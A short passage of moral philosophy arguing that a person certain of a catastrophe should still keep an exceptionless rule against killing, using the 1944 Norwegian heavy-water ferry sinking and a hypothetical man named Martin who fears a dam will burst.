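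Yudkowsky gives a real case that tests such rules. In 1944, Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. The ferry's watchman had found them on board and agreed to keep quiet, believing they were hiding from the Gestapo. They thanked him but did not warn him. Eighteen people died. Yudkowsky thinks Germany would very likely have failed to build a bomb anyway, but he can't bring himself to condemn the saboteurs.

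So a rule without exceptions is probably false as an account of what is right, but it may still be the best rule for Martin to live by. If he adds "unless I am certain", the exception will apply whenever he feels certain, which is when he most needs the rule. Another participant in the Sarah Connor discussion added that if people know you will abandon your ethics whenever you think the world is at stake, even your allies won't trust you at those moments, which could also get everybody killed.

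Unlike Martin, the saboteurs were also soldiers in a war against an occupying army, and their superiors in London had approved the sinking. Other people had examined the plan and could have stopped it.

Ordinary morality also has exceptions for private citizens. The woman who smashed a car window to reach a toddler could see the child, and almost any passerby would have agreed with her. Martin can't show anyone that the dam will burst, the people who have looked into it disagree with him, and nobody could undo the killing. If he feels he must break some rule, he could chain himself to the gates of the dam. That would be trespassing, but if he was wrong, the company would have lost a morning's work.
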